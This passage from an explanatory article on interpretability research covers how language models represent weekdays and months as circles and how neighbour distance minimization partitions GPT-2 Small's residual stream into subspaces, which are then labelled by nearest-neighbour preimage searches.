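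The model does use circles for this addition, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, like decimal digits, instead of every 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the sums to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. The model uses these same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

This is compatible with the earlier intervention, which changed only the starting day. Llama can read the day off the weekday circle and convert it to a number before adding. But this finding weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama, the late circle of answers is more likely how the model stores the result than how it computes it. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral, which may do the task differently.

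### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days on the circle are meaningful. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but doubted the interpretation. With explicit clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they then pushed the day's activation halfway to the next day along the circle, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction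 outside the weekday plane, derived from the difference between late and early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day at that token almost entirely outside the circle.

They also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. Little changed near each of the seven days, but the output changed quickly between them, as if the model were switching from one day to the next. This evidence is weaker because much of the pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves.

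Gupta and colleagues' experiment on ordinary web text matters most for labelling. They projected activations at weekday tokens onto the weekday plane and found that occurrences of the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their centre. The centres of neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so a nearest-neighbour search in this plane would often return the wrong day. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. To remove this shift, they put each of the seven days at the end of the same text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. Engels and colleagues had rebuilt each activation from the weekday cluster alone before plotting it, which may have removed much of the same shift.

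### Why a model would arrange months in a circle

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, going whichever way around the year is shorter. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that the map from values to directions and its inverse are both continuous. The directions must then have the same topology as the values: a loop for dates, an open curve for historical years, and seven separate points for a feature with just seven values. The theory is equally compatible with the seven points of Gupta and colleagues and with a continuous ring.

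Their second assumption is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance and falls as the distance grows. From this they prove that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the distance travelled in the feature. The straight-line distance between two activations may not be proportional to that distance, because the curve may bend.

They tested this on the GPT-2 years that Engels and colleagues had found. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When they measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the differences between years correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve. So although a label such as "year" is correct, it leaves out that the model appears to represent how long ago a year was, in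 steps that get coarser further back.

They also plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions. The circles that looked flat in two dimensions are loops that weave up and down through the third. Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending is useful because later layers begin by taking dot products, and a dot product can extract more functions of the same value from a curve that bends through more dimensions.

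The bending may also have a simpler source. In Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the authors point out that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved what follows from this for word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such counts. Apart from a constant factor, the coordinates of month number m are

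a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The first pair traces a circle. The later pairs go around two or more times per year, with smaller amplitudes, and bend the circle out of its plane. Months in large language models follow the predicted shape closely. The circle still appeared when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and recovers the month circle as one case.

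A model can therefore learn a circle from the statistics of its training text without using it for arithmetic, which would explain why GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but does only about as well as chance at arithmetic with them.

### What clustering can miss

Clusters miss anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is a particular worry for curved features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs tend to recover these features poorly, in fragments, somewhere between a compact set of directions that spans the whole curve and many directions that each cover a small piece of it. Clustering can reunite the fragments only if their directions are similar enough. In Mistral, the weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range of similarity thresholds, but below that range everything merged into one cluster, and above it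 each direction formed its own. Researchers can tune the threshold by looking for the expected cluster only if they already know the feature.

The method is also limited by what a person can recognize in the plots. Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 of the 2,700 in Mistral, and found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features in Mistral. Weekdays and months are easy to recognize when they appear in order around a circle, but a plane organized by a property that has no familiar order, or that the current token doesn't reveal, would look like a cloud of mixed colours.

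Several clusters scored higher than the circles, but no one could say what they represent. Engels and colleagues leave open whether they failed to interpret some of these, most such features need more than two dimensions, the clustering was too weak, or there aren't many to find. Later results suggest that the clustering is at least part of the problem. On known GPT-2 circuits, a baseline built from SAE features scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.71 for the partition that Huang and Hahn learned directly from activations.

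## Splitting the whole residual stream by neighbour distance

Huang and Hahn (ICLR 2026) find subspaces without an SAE. Their method, neighbour distance minimization (NDM), rotates activation space until each activation has a close neighbour inside every subspace. Nobody has to label data or guess beforehand what the subspaces will encode.

The link between neighbour distance and meaning depends on a hypothesis about which features a model stores in the same dimensions.

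### Features that exclude each other

Huang and Hahn start from the idea that mutually exclusive features can share dimensions with little harm. They suppose that features come in groups, with at most one active per group, and that the groups vary independently. For example, the possible previous tokens would form one group and the possible positions in the text another. Overlapping directions from different groups would interfere whenever both groups are active, so training should make the groups' subspaces perpendicular.

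They tested this on a small network that Elhage and colleagues designed in 2022 to study superposition:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of 40 features, and W compresses them into an activation h with 12 entries. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The second line estimates the 40 strengths from h. The features form two groups of 20. Each group has no active feature on a quarter of inputs. On the rest, one of its features, chosen at random, is active with a strength between 0 and 1.

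After training, the reconstruction missed 5.9% of the variance in the features. Directions from different groups were perpendicular, while directions within a group overlapped, and each group took up five dimensions. The inputs were the network's only source of information about the groups.

The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, and some directions from different groups overlapped slightly. Both groups were active together on only 6% of inputs, compared with 56% in the first experiment, so the network gained little by keeping them apart.

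Having too few dimensions had a similar effect. With four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features and 10 dimensions, the network superposed the two groups of 15, whose individual features occur less often. It missed 16.6% of the variance with 10 dimensions and 6.6% with 12. With 16 dimensions, more than it needed, the network also made some directions within the same group perpendicular.

A language model meets both conditions for weaker separation. Many groups, such as the days of the week, are inactive in most text, and a model with 768 dimensions has far more of these groups than it can keep perpendicular. The groups for the previous token and for position are nearly always active, because almost every token has both, so they should get subspaces of their own. The hypothesis therefore gives us reason to expect a few general-purpose subspaces, but much less reason to expect one for every topic.

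*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives a related prediction from theory. If several conditionally independent hidden factors generate the data, a transformer that represents them separately should give each factor its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. The dimensions of these subspaces should then add up to the dimension of the space they span together, which researchers can check once they have found the subspaces.

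### Measuring a partition by its nearest neighbours

In the toy network, we can read the subspaces off W. In a language model, nobody knows the true features, so NDM has to work from the activations alone. It looks for an orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n^(s), ĥ_n*^(s))

N is the number of activations, and ĥ_n^(s) is the part of activation n that falls in subspace s after the rotation. n* is the index of the other activation nearest to n in that subspace, so an activation usually has different neighbours in different subspaces. The distance is Euclidean. R must stay orthogonal, because otherwise the method could reduce every distance to zero by shrinking the space.

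Six points are enough to see why this favours the right partition. Take three directions of length 1 in the xy-plane, 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

They form a group of three mutually exclusive features. A second group has two features, z = +1 and z = −1. Combining each direction with each value of z gives six points in three dimensions.

Suppose we split the space into the xy-plane and the z-axis. In the plane, the two points in each direction coincide because they differ only in z. On the z-axis, three points are at +1 and three are at −1. Every point has a neighbour at distance 0 in each subspace, so the loss is 0.

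Now suppose we split it into the xz-plane and the y-axis. In the xz-plane, the second and third directions coincide because both have x = −0.5, so each of their four points has a neighbour at distance 0. The two points of the first direction, at (1, 1) and (1, −1), are each 1.5 from their nearest neighbours, which have x = −0.5 and the same z. On the y-axis, every point coincides with another, so all the distances are 0. The distances across both subspaces total 3, or 0.5 for each of the six points.

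| Partition | Cost in the plane | Cost on the axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy and z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xz and y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| yz and x | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

The wrong partitions put features from different groups into one plane, where each combination of features has its own position and the points spread out. The xz-plane gives shorter neighbour distances than the yz-plane only because one of the three directions lies exactly along the x-axis, which makes the other two coincide in that plane.

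In the toy network, features also vary in strength, so their points lie along lines and rarely coincide. The comparison then depends on how many points we search. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári, 2010) proves that for n points spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube, the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). With a hundred times as many points, neighbours are a hundred times closer on a line but only ten times closer in a plane. A subspace with a single group therefore has an advantage that grows as we search more points.

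In larger subspaces, finding a closer neighbour requires searching many more activations. If activations filled a 32-dimensional subspace evenly, searching 25 times as many of them would bring the nearest neighbour only about 10% closer.

To train R, NDM takes a batch of activations, rotates them, and searches a much larger set for each one's nearest neighbour in each subspace. It then adjusts R slightly to bring the pairs closer together, and searches again with a new batch. Each adjustment treats the neighbours as fixed, even though changing R can change which activation is nearest. This is one reason the optimization is unusual and can get stuck.

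### Why short distances suggest independence

The hypothesis about groups may hold only roughly in a real model. Huang and Hahn offer a second justification that doesn't depend on it. Entropy measures how widely a variable spreads over its possible values, and the total correlation of several subspaces is

C = Σ_s H(X_s) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

where H(X_s) is the entropy of the activations' parts in subspace s, and the last term is the entropy of the whole activation. C is zero if the subspaces are independent. With two subspaces, it equals their mutual information. A rotation changes the separate entropies but not the entropy of the whole, so any rotation that lowers the sum of the separate entropies also lowers C.

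Closely packed points have low entropy, and there is a standard way to estimate one from the other. In the form that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, give for a subspace of d dimensions, it is

H(X) ≈ (d/N) Σ_n log ε(n) + constant

where ε(n) is twice the distance from point n to its nearest neighbour, and the constant depends only on d and N. So if NDM shortens the distances, it should lower the entropies and make the subspaces less dependent.

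Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic, and the formula shows why. NDM adds up distances, whereas the estimate adds up their logarithms. Suppose two subspaces have the same number of dimensions, and every neighbour is 10 away in one and 1 away in the other. A different rotation changes these distances to 9 and 1.5. The sum falls from 11 to 10.5, so the new rotation scores better under NDM. But the sum of the logarithms rises from 2.30 to 2.60, so the estimated total correlation increases. NDM gives more weight to subspaces where activations are far apart, even if a small change in a subspace where they are close together would matter more for independence.

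The factor d is also missing from NDM's objective, and from the version of the estimate in Huang and Hahn's paper. Under the standard formula, a subspace of 128 dimensions should count four times as much as one of 32. Omitting d makes no difference at the start of training, when all subspaces have the same size, but it does once some have merged.

Within a single subspace, the mismatch is small. Pál and colleagues show that sums of plain distances estimate Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Ordinary entropy is the case of order 1. For 32 dimensions the order is 31/32, so a shorter average distance means lower entropy in almost the ordinary sense. The problem comes mainly from adding the subspaces together.

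Their proof requires the data to have a density, so the points must spread over the whole subspace. NDM's hypothesis is that the points concentrate on thin lines, where this kind of entropy would be minus infinity. The two justifications therefore rest on different idealizations, and real activations presumably fall somewhere between them.

In preliminary experiments, using plain distance in the objective worked at least as well as using its logarithm. Better evidence comes from estimating mutual information directly. In all four layers of GPT-2 Small studied, the estimate was clearly lower between NDM's subspaces than between subspaces of the same sizes taken from the unrotated activations.

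Low mutual information between subspaces doesn't make a partition meaningful, though. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, splitting up the residual stream's entries without rotating them already gave many nearly independent subspaces, which is surprising if the stream's axes are arbitrary. But when Huang and Hahn swapped the contents of those subspaces between inputs, the subspaces did not separate the model's mechanisms as well as NDM's did.

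Signal-processing researchers have studied a closely related problem, called independent subspace analysis, since the 1990s. *Information Theoretical Estimators Toolbox* (2014) describes it as a cocktail party problem with independent groups. Several conversations take place in one room, and the task is to recover each one from microphones that record mixtures of them. In the version that Pál and colleagues use to test their estimator, all sources have the same known number of dimensions, but any invertible matrix may have mixed them. NDM has to find the sizes, and it allows only rotations and reflections. If a model stores two independent variables in subspaces that meet at 60 degrees, no rotation can give each variable its own subspace.

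### Choosing the number and size of the subspaces

The objective can compare rotations only when the subspace sizes are fixed. In the six-point example, splitting the space into three separate axes also gives an objective value of 0, although this cuts the group of three directions in half. Smaller subspaces make close neighbours easier to find, so minimizing distance over all possible sizes would favour the smallest ones.

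NDM therefore chooses the sizes using the mutual information between subspaces instead. It begins with many small subspaces of equal size and trains R for a while. Then it estimates the mutual information between every pair, merges the pairs that share too much, and continues training with the new sizes. It repeats this until no pair's mutual information is above a threshold.

The estimates come from the first of two methods by Kraskov and colleagues. For each activation, the method finds the k-th nearest neighbour in the two subspaces jointly, counting the distance between two activations as the larger of their distances in the two subspaces. It then counts how many other activations are closer than that in each subspace on its own, which gives two numbers, n_x and n_y. The estimate is

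I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the subspaces are independent, many activations are close in one and far apart in the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is low. If one subspace determines the other, activations that are close in one are close in both, and the counts stay low.

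Kraskov and colleagues found in numerical tests that the estimate averages zero for independent variables, though they could not prove it. They also warn that this method has larger systematic errors than their other one in very high dimensions. NDM applies it to pairs with at least 64 combined dimensions, so the estimated amounts may be somewhat inaccurate.

Larger subspaces can share more information because they hold more. Huang and Hahn correct for this by dividing each estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions, a very rough measure of how much entropy there is to share. They sort the pairs above the threshold and merge the highest-scoring pairs first, using each subspace at most once per round and merging at most one pair for every eight subspaces. Merging leaves R unchanged, but NDM then looks for neighbours in the combined subspace.

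For the six points, we can calculate the mutual information exactly. The value of y determines x, so the mutual information between the x- and y-axes is the entropy of x, 0.64 nats, or 0.32 when divided by the two dimensions. The z-axis has no mutual information with either. With the threshold of 0.04 used in the toy experiments, NDM would merge x with y and keep z separate, which restores the correct partition.

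In GPT-2 Small, NDM starts from 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions and can merge at most three pairs in the first round. In layer 9 it ended with 13 subspaces: one of 128 dimensions, two of 96, four of 64 and six that never merged. In the other three layers it ended with 11 or 12.

These numbers depend on the threshold. With the largest search and the shorter of two training schedules, a threshold of 0.02 left five or six subspaces per layer, while 0.05 left between 10 and 16. One run is therefore not enough to conclude that a layer of GPT-2 has 13 variables.

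The threshold can also miss small variables that two subspaces share. For two subspaces of 32 dimensions, 0.04 corresponds to 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits. A yes-or-no property carries at most one bit, so both subspaces could hold a full copy of it without that alone causing a merger. NDM also never splits subspaces, so later training cannot undo a bad merger.

### What NDM recovered in the toy networks

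Huang and Hahn applied NDM to four of the toy networks, where they could compare the result with the true groups. They started with two-dimensional subspaces and used the same settings throughout.

For the network with two groups of 20, NDM found two six-dimensional subspaces, each of which depended on only one group. Each group needed five dimensions, but a partition has to assign every dimension to a subspace, including the two left over.

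In the network with four groups in 12 dimensions, there were six small subspaces before the merging rule was applied, each containing features from just one group. Two pairs had a mutual information per dimension of 0.55 and 0.49, and every other pair was below 0.03, so a wide range of thresholds would have led to the same four subspaces. The effect of the threshold in GPT-2 suggests that the gap is much smaller there.

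The objective also tracked how well NDM had separated the groups. Early in training on the same network, when some subspaces still mixed features from different groups, the average distance to the nearest of 1,024 activations was 0.016. It fell to 0.004 once every subspace contained a single group. With four activations to search, the distance fell only from 0.340 to 0.322. Yet the toy experiments worked only with this smaller search, and Huang and Hahn don't know why.

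On the two larger networks, one with 160 features in two groups and the other with 400 in four, the result was close to the true partition but not exact. A few subspaces still contained two groups when merging began, so the subspace sizes after merging were imperfect. The mutual information estimates were usually right. The error arose because R had settled in a local minimum, where no small rotation reduces the distances although a better arrangement exists further away. Longer training and different optimizer settings did not help.

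As a partial remedy, every 3,000 steps they picked the subspace with the largest distances and another with large distances that shared information with it. They then mixed the two with a random rotation and let training separate them again. This helped in the small networks, but less so as the number of features and dimensions grew. It did not help in preliminary tests on language models, so they didn't use it on those models.

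This leaves the GPT-2 results uncertain. In a toy network, a researcher can see that a subspace contains two groups. When a subspace in a language model appears to encode two things, that might reflect how the model works, or training might have got stuck.

### Settings and cost in language models

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn trained a separate partition of the residual stream after each of layers 4, 6, 8 and 9, using activations from MiniPile, a varied collection of text. They set the starting subspace size to 32, half the dimension of an attention head, and used batches of 128 activations. They tried all 24 combinations of three search sizes, two intervals between mergers and four thresholds, and chose the one that did best in causal tests on known GPT-2 circuits. NDM trains without labels, but choosing its settings this way relied on prior knowledge of those circuits.

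The best settings were 409,600 activations searched for each neighbour, 8,000 steps between mergers and a threshold of 0.04. With these settings, each batch requires about 52 million distance calculations per subspace. The first merger came after 20,000 training steps, and training stopped after about 80,000.

| Model | Starting size | Threshold | Steps | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
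| GPT-2 Small | 32 | 0.04 | about 80,000 | about 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.02 | about 80,000 | about 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72 | 0.01 | about 50,000 | about 8 |

The H100 is a data-centre graphics processor made by Nvidia. The hours are for one activation site and one combination of settings, so partitioning GPT-2 Small at one site after each of its 12 layers would take about 24 hours without any tuning. A small research group could manage this. Covering every layer of a larger model would take considerably longer, and Huang and Hahn studied only one site in each of the two larger models.

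They also could not explore the settings fully. More training steps and larger searches generally gave better results, but with a fixed budget, increasing one means reducing the other. They did little testing of other starting sizes, though they consider the starting size important. More computation might improve the results, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### Alternatives that worked less well

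Merging small pieces fixes the minimum size in advance, so an alternative is to start with the whole space and divide it. Huang and Hahn tried this too. To split a subspace in two, they trained a separate rotation for each of several possible size ratios and kept the split with the lowest mutual information per dimension. They then split the resulting parts the same way until none could be separated further.

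This produces a tree of subspaces at different levels of detail, which could be useful for interpretation. For example, a subspace for the current token might split into one for the token itself and another for knowledge the model has retrieved about it. But preliminary results were no better than with merging, and training took longer because the method discards all but one rotation at each split.

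The results also depended on the starting point. Splitting 100 dimensions into 25 and 75 is mathematically the same problem as splitting them into 75 and 25, but the two orders gave quite different results. A method that reliably found the best rotation would give the same answer both times, so this is further evidence of local minima in real models.

Huang and Hahn also tried to minimize mutual information more directly, through adversarial training. One network receives parts from two subspaces and is trained to classify whether they come from the same activation or from two different ones, which it can do if the subspaces share information. R is then trained to make this classification harder, much as an image generator can be trained against a network that detects fakes. When they measured the result with the estimator of Kraskov and colleagues, mutual information had not fallen significantly.

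A simpler adversarial method worked better. It trained two networks to predict the contents of each subspace from the other, and trained R to make those predictions fail. Mutual information was still much higher than with the splitting version of NDM, and training was harder. Huang and Hahn point out that the failures may come from the difficulty of training two opposing systems at once rather than from a fault in the objectives. The neighbour-distance objective doesn't require training an opposing system, which may be its main practical advantage.

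### Perpendicular subspaces of at least 32 dimensions

In GPT-2, NDM can only find subspaces that are perpendicular to each other and whose number of dimensions is a multiple of 32. It therefore cannot isolate a circle of weekdays, which spans only two dimensions. The circle ends up in a larger subspace with other information or spread over several subspaces. Huang and Hahn expect the same for variables with few possible values, such as whether a text is positive or negative. They suggest starting from smaller subspaces, but this would mean more subspaces, and the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of that number.

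Dalili and Mahdavi let the number of dimensions in use vary between blocks of their block-sparse dictionary. They penalize each block's singular values, which measure how strongly it uses its different dimensions, so that unneeded dimensions can drop out. A two-dimensional feature can then occupy two dimensions of a larger block. This is easier in a dictionary than in a partition, where any dimension removed from one subspace must be added to another.

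Strict perpendicularity is harder to judge. Groups in the toy networks were perpendicular when they were often active together and there were enough dimensions. Huang and Hahn tested NDM on toy networks chosen for their clear perpendicular structure, but not on those where groups overlapped. They could not interpret some of the small subspaces in GPT-2, and they list the perpendicularity assumption as a possible reason, along with insufficient training and variables that are hard to recognize from inputs.

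Independence is a debatable criterion because it depends on the texts as well as the model, whereas a researcher who wants to understand the computation cares about which parts the model can use separately. A city's country largely determines its continent, so the two have high mutual information in any text about cities. NDM might therefore merge them even if the model stored them separately and later layers used them for different purposes. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this, and for that reason did not test whether NDM separates such attributes.

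NDM also assumes that one partition suits every token. *From Directions to Regions*, a later paper on decomposing activations without labels, drops this assumption. It uses a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that covers activation space with many overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and main directions of variation. Each activation is then described by the centre of its region and its displacement from that centre. The directions that matter in one region need not matter in another, which could suit properties that only some tokens have. But NDM's subspaces resemble variables in a program because each has the same location for every input, and this design loses that resemblance because a coordinate in one region has no fixed counterpart in another.

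## Labelling eleven subspaces of GPT-2 Small from their preimages

NDM returns a rotation and a list of subspace sizes, neither of which shows what any subspace encodes. To find out, Huang and Hahn searched for preimages inside one subspace at a time. They did this most thoroughly for the residual stream after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, where NDM had ended with 11 subspaces.

### A database of stored activations

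Huang and Hahn searched a fixed set of 2,000 random sequences from MiniPile and 2,000 task prompts, rather than generating inputs with a decoder. Half of the prompts are sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The other half look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32.

Running GPT-2 on these inputs produced 1,178,970 activations after each of layers 4, 6, 8 and 9. The prompts are only a sentence long, so almost all activations come from MiniPile, which contributes nearly 600 per sequence.

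For layer 4, they split each activation into 11 parts, one per subspace, and stored each subspace's parts in a separate search index. They built the indexes with FAISS, a library that finds similar vectors quickly. Each entry links to its token and the text before it. To interpret an activation in subspace 7, for example, a researcher searches the seventh index for every entry whose cosine similarity with the activation's seventh part exceeds a threshold, usually 0.85, then compares the linked texts.

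A cosine of 0.85 is an angle of about 32 degrees, which is close in a space with many dimensions, where most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. If activations pointed evenly in all directions of a 32-dimensional subspace, each would have less than a one in a billion chance of lying within 32 degrees of the query, and a search through 1.2 million would almost always return nothing. So when a search returns a long list, the activations must be clustered, though the reason may not be interesting.

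### One token in four subspaces

Their main example is the word "a" in a passage about copyrighted work that someone may use "under a different licence". They searched for neighbours of the same activation in four subspaces:

| Subspace | Dimensions | What the neighbours of "a" have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | The current token is "a" |
| 6 | 64 | The previous token is "under" |
| 7 | 32 | The token is at about position 118 |
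| 8 | 32 | The text is about licences or permission |

In the whole space, a close neighbour would have to match on all four properties at once, and few tokens could. About one token in fifty of English text is "a", so the database should contain more than 20,000 of them. It has at most about 2,000 tokens at position 118. Only about 40 tokens should meet both conditions, and quite possibly none of those also follows "under" in a text about licences. Searching each subspace separately gives a long list of texts for each property. The texts on each list differ in almost everything else, so the shared property is easy to see.

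The separate searches also keep a large component from hiding a small one, as it can in a comparison of whole activations.

### From one activation to the whole subspace

Each of these lists gives a value, such as "under" or 118. To find the variable that takes this value, Huang and Hahn kept the subspace fixed and moved the query to other tokens. For two of the subspaces, they used four consecutive words from the same passage:

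| Query token | Shared in subspace 2 | Shared in subspace 6 |
|---|---|---|
| under | current token "under" | previous tokens "copyrighted" and "work" |
| a | current token "a" | previous token "under" |
| different | current token "different" | previous token "a" |
| licence | current token "licence" | previous token "different" |

In subspace 2, the neighbours always share the query token, and in subspace 6 they share the token before it, so "current token" and "previous token" are reasonable labels. In subspace 7, the neighbours of "under" are at about position 117 and those of "different" at about 119. For two queries from much later in their texts, the neighbours are at around positions 384 and 565.

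Subspace 8 is harder to judge because the person reading the list of neighbours decides how broadly to describe its topic, whereas anyone can look up a position. Queries from other texts had neighbours on clearly different topics: medical or physical processes described in technical language, and online announcements urging readers to do something. But for "under", "a" and "different", the descriptions were software licences and permission, licences and permission, and software development. The topic can hardly have changed within three words. The activation may have shifted a little, or somebody may have summarized similar lists in different words.

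Huang and Hahn see this second step as the main advantage over an ordinary SAE. They expect a single preimage to be about as easy to interpret as a single SAE direction. They also think that an SAE trained inside a subspace, with only one direction active at a time, would probably learn directions at the centres of the clusters that preimage searches find. But an SAE of the whole space doesn't group its directions by type. It might have one direction for "the previous token is John" and another for "the previous token is Mary", with nothing to connect them, so a researcher has to label thousands of directions one by one. By contrast, after a few searches in subspace 6, the researcher can predict what the next search will show.

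### The eleven labels

Huang and Hahn's labels for layer 4 are as follows, with the details they give for individual subspaces:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | Local context: the current token, sometimes a short phrase |
| 1 | 128 | Local context: the current token, in fine detail |
| 2 | 96 | Local context: almost only the exact current token |
| 3 | 96 | Local context |
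| 4 | 64 | Repetition of the current token |
| 5 | 64 | Local context |
| 6 | 64 | Previous token, with almost nothing about the current one |
| 7 | 32 | Position in the text |
| 8 | 32 | Topic, or the main thing described |
| 9 | 32 | No clear label |
| 10 | 32 | No clear label |

The dimensions add up to 768, so the table covers the entire residual stream. But the five subspaces labelled "local context" take up 512, two thirds of the total, and Huang and Hahn say only that they encode slightly different information. The previous token, position and topic together take up 128 dimensions.

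Five subspaces all encode the current token, which is odd because NDM merges subspaces that share too much information. The merging rule probably explains part of this. It allows 0.04 nats of mutual information per dimension, so two 128-dimensional subspaces can share up to 10.24 nats. If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were equally common, the current token would carry 10.82 nats of information. It carries considerably less because some tokens are far more common than others. Subspaces 0 and 1 could therefore each hold a complete copy of the current token without being merged. Subspaces 3 and 5 have 160 dimensions between them, so their limit is 6.4 nats, and any overlap is more likely to be partial.

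Huang and Hahn show one difference between subspaces 0 and 1 by searching both for neighbours of the same occurrence of "John". The neighbours in subspace 1 were all "John", while those in subspace 0 were various first names in texts that mention more than one person. This suggests that subspace 0 encodes the token more coarsely and reflects slightly more of the context.

The second half of that reading could come from the choice of texts in the database. A thousand of the 4,000 texts are task prompts that each name two people. Many first names in the database therefore have another name nearby, and a list of first names would tend to share that property whether or not the model represents it. To rule this out, one would compare how often a second person appears alongside the neighbours and alongside other first names in the database.

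### When the meaning changes with the input

The label for subspace 0 has to cover phrases as well as single tokens. In a text containing "for a while", the neighbours of "for" and "a" shared only the token itself, but the neighbours of "while" shared the whole phrase. Huang and Hahn confirmed this by looking at more examples and trying other thresholds. They suggest that the subspace holds the current unit of meaning, and that the model in effect treats some common phrases as single tokens.

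This is plausible, since treating a fixed phrase differently from its separate words should help a language model predict text. However, the label "unit of meaning" is flexible enough to fit neighbours that share one token (a word) or three (a phrase). A stricter test would be to list common phrases in advance and predict that their last tokens will cluster by phrase, while those of rarer combinations of the same words will not.

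The meaning of subspace 4 changes more drastically between inputs. When the current token is fairly uncommon and has already occurred several times in the text, its neighbours are other repeated tokens. This happens with "water" in a text that mentions water many times. When the token isn't repeated, as with one occurrence of "ac", its neighbours have the same current token. A repetition signal would be useful to induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

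Huang and Hahn offer two explanations. The model may store the current token in the subspace by default and overwrite it when a repetition occurs. Alternatively, NDM may have failed to separate a subspace for repetition from one for the current token, leaving parts of both in this subspace.

Preimages alone can't decide between these, because simply adding the two kinds of information produces the same pattern. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 for a repeated token and 0 otherwise, and the other two coordinates identify the token:

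| Pair of tokens | Activations | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Different, both repeated | (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) | 0.9 |
| Different, neither repeated | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Same, only one repeated | (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.32 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the search groups repeated tokens together and separates the others by identity. The token's identity has not been overwritten and is still in (3, 1, 0), but the larger coordinate hides it, just as a large subspace hides a small one in a search over the whole space. Removing the direction that repeated tokens share and searching again would distinguish the two explanations. If the remaining parts grouped by token, the subspace would contain both variables.

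### What cosine similarity discards

In subspace 9, almost all activations point in nearly the same direction. A search from any token therefore returns most of the database, and the returned texts have nothing in common.

The activations differ in length, which cosine similarity ignores. Most of the variation in this subspace lies along the shared direction, and the lengths in Huang and Hahn's examples range from about 10 to 50.

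NDM measures neighbours by ordinary distance, which takes length into account. That may be why it isolated this direction, since points close to a single line tend to have near neighbours. So NDM can respond to differences in length that the labelling method can't detect.

Huang and Hahn looked at the lengths directly and found that the length is almost always small when the current token is in the middle of a word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. For the end-of-sequence token, it is about 2,000. They found no pattern that explains the rest. Subspace 10 also has many activations in one direction, though fewer than subspace 9, and they reached no conclusion about it either.

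A search could keep more information about length by using Euclidean distance, or by subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine. If three activations pointed in the same direction with lengths 10, 30 and 50, subtracting their average would give −20, 0 and 20, and the cosine between the shortest and the longest would change from 1 to −1. The original cosine would still be better for a subspace where length only reflects how strongly a property is present.

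A subspace without a label may still affect the model's computation. In subspace 9 after layer 8, as in subspace 9 after layer 4, nearly all activations point in one direction, and the activation for the end-of-sequence token is very long. Yet in patching tests on sentences with two names, the layer 8 subspace had the largest effect of any in that layer when the researchers changed the position of the repeated name. They suggest that it may signal later heads not to attend to a certain part of the context. The inputs that produce such a signal need not have anything recognizable in common, so a researcher might have to look at the heads that use the subspace to understand it.

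### The labels after layer 9

Huang and Hahn also tried to label all 13 subspaces after layer 9. They used NDM to learn each layer's partition separately and numbered the subspaces by size, so subspace 4 in one layer doesn't necessarily correspond to subspace 4 in another.

| Label after layer 9 | Subspaces | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local context, often as long as a clause | 0, 1, 2, 3, 8 | 416 |
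| Output of induction heads | 4 | 64 |
| Topic, or the main thing described | 5 | 64 |
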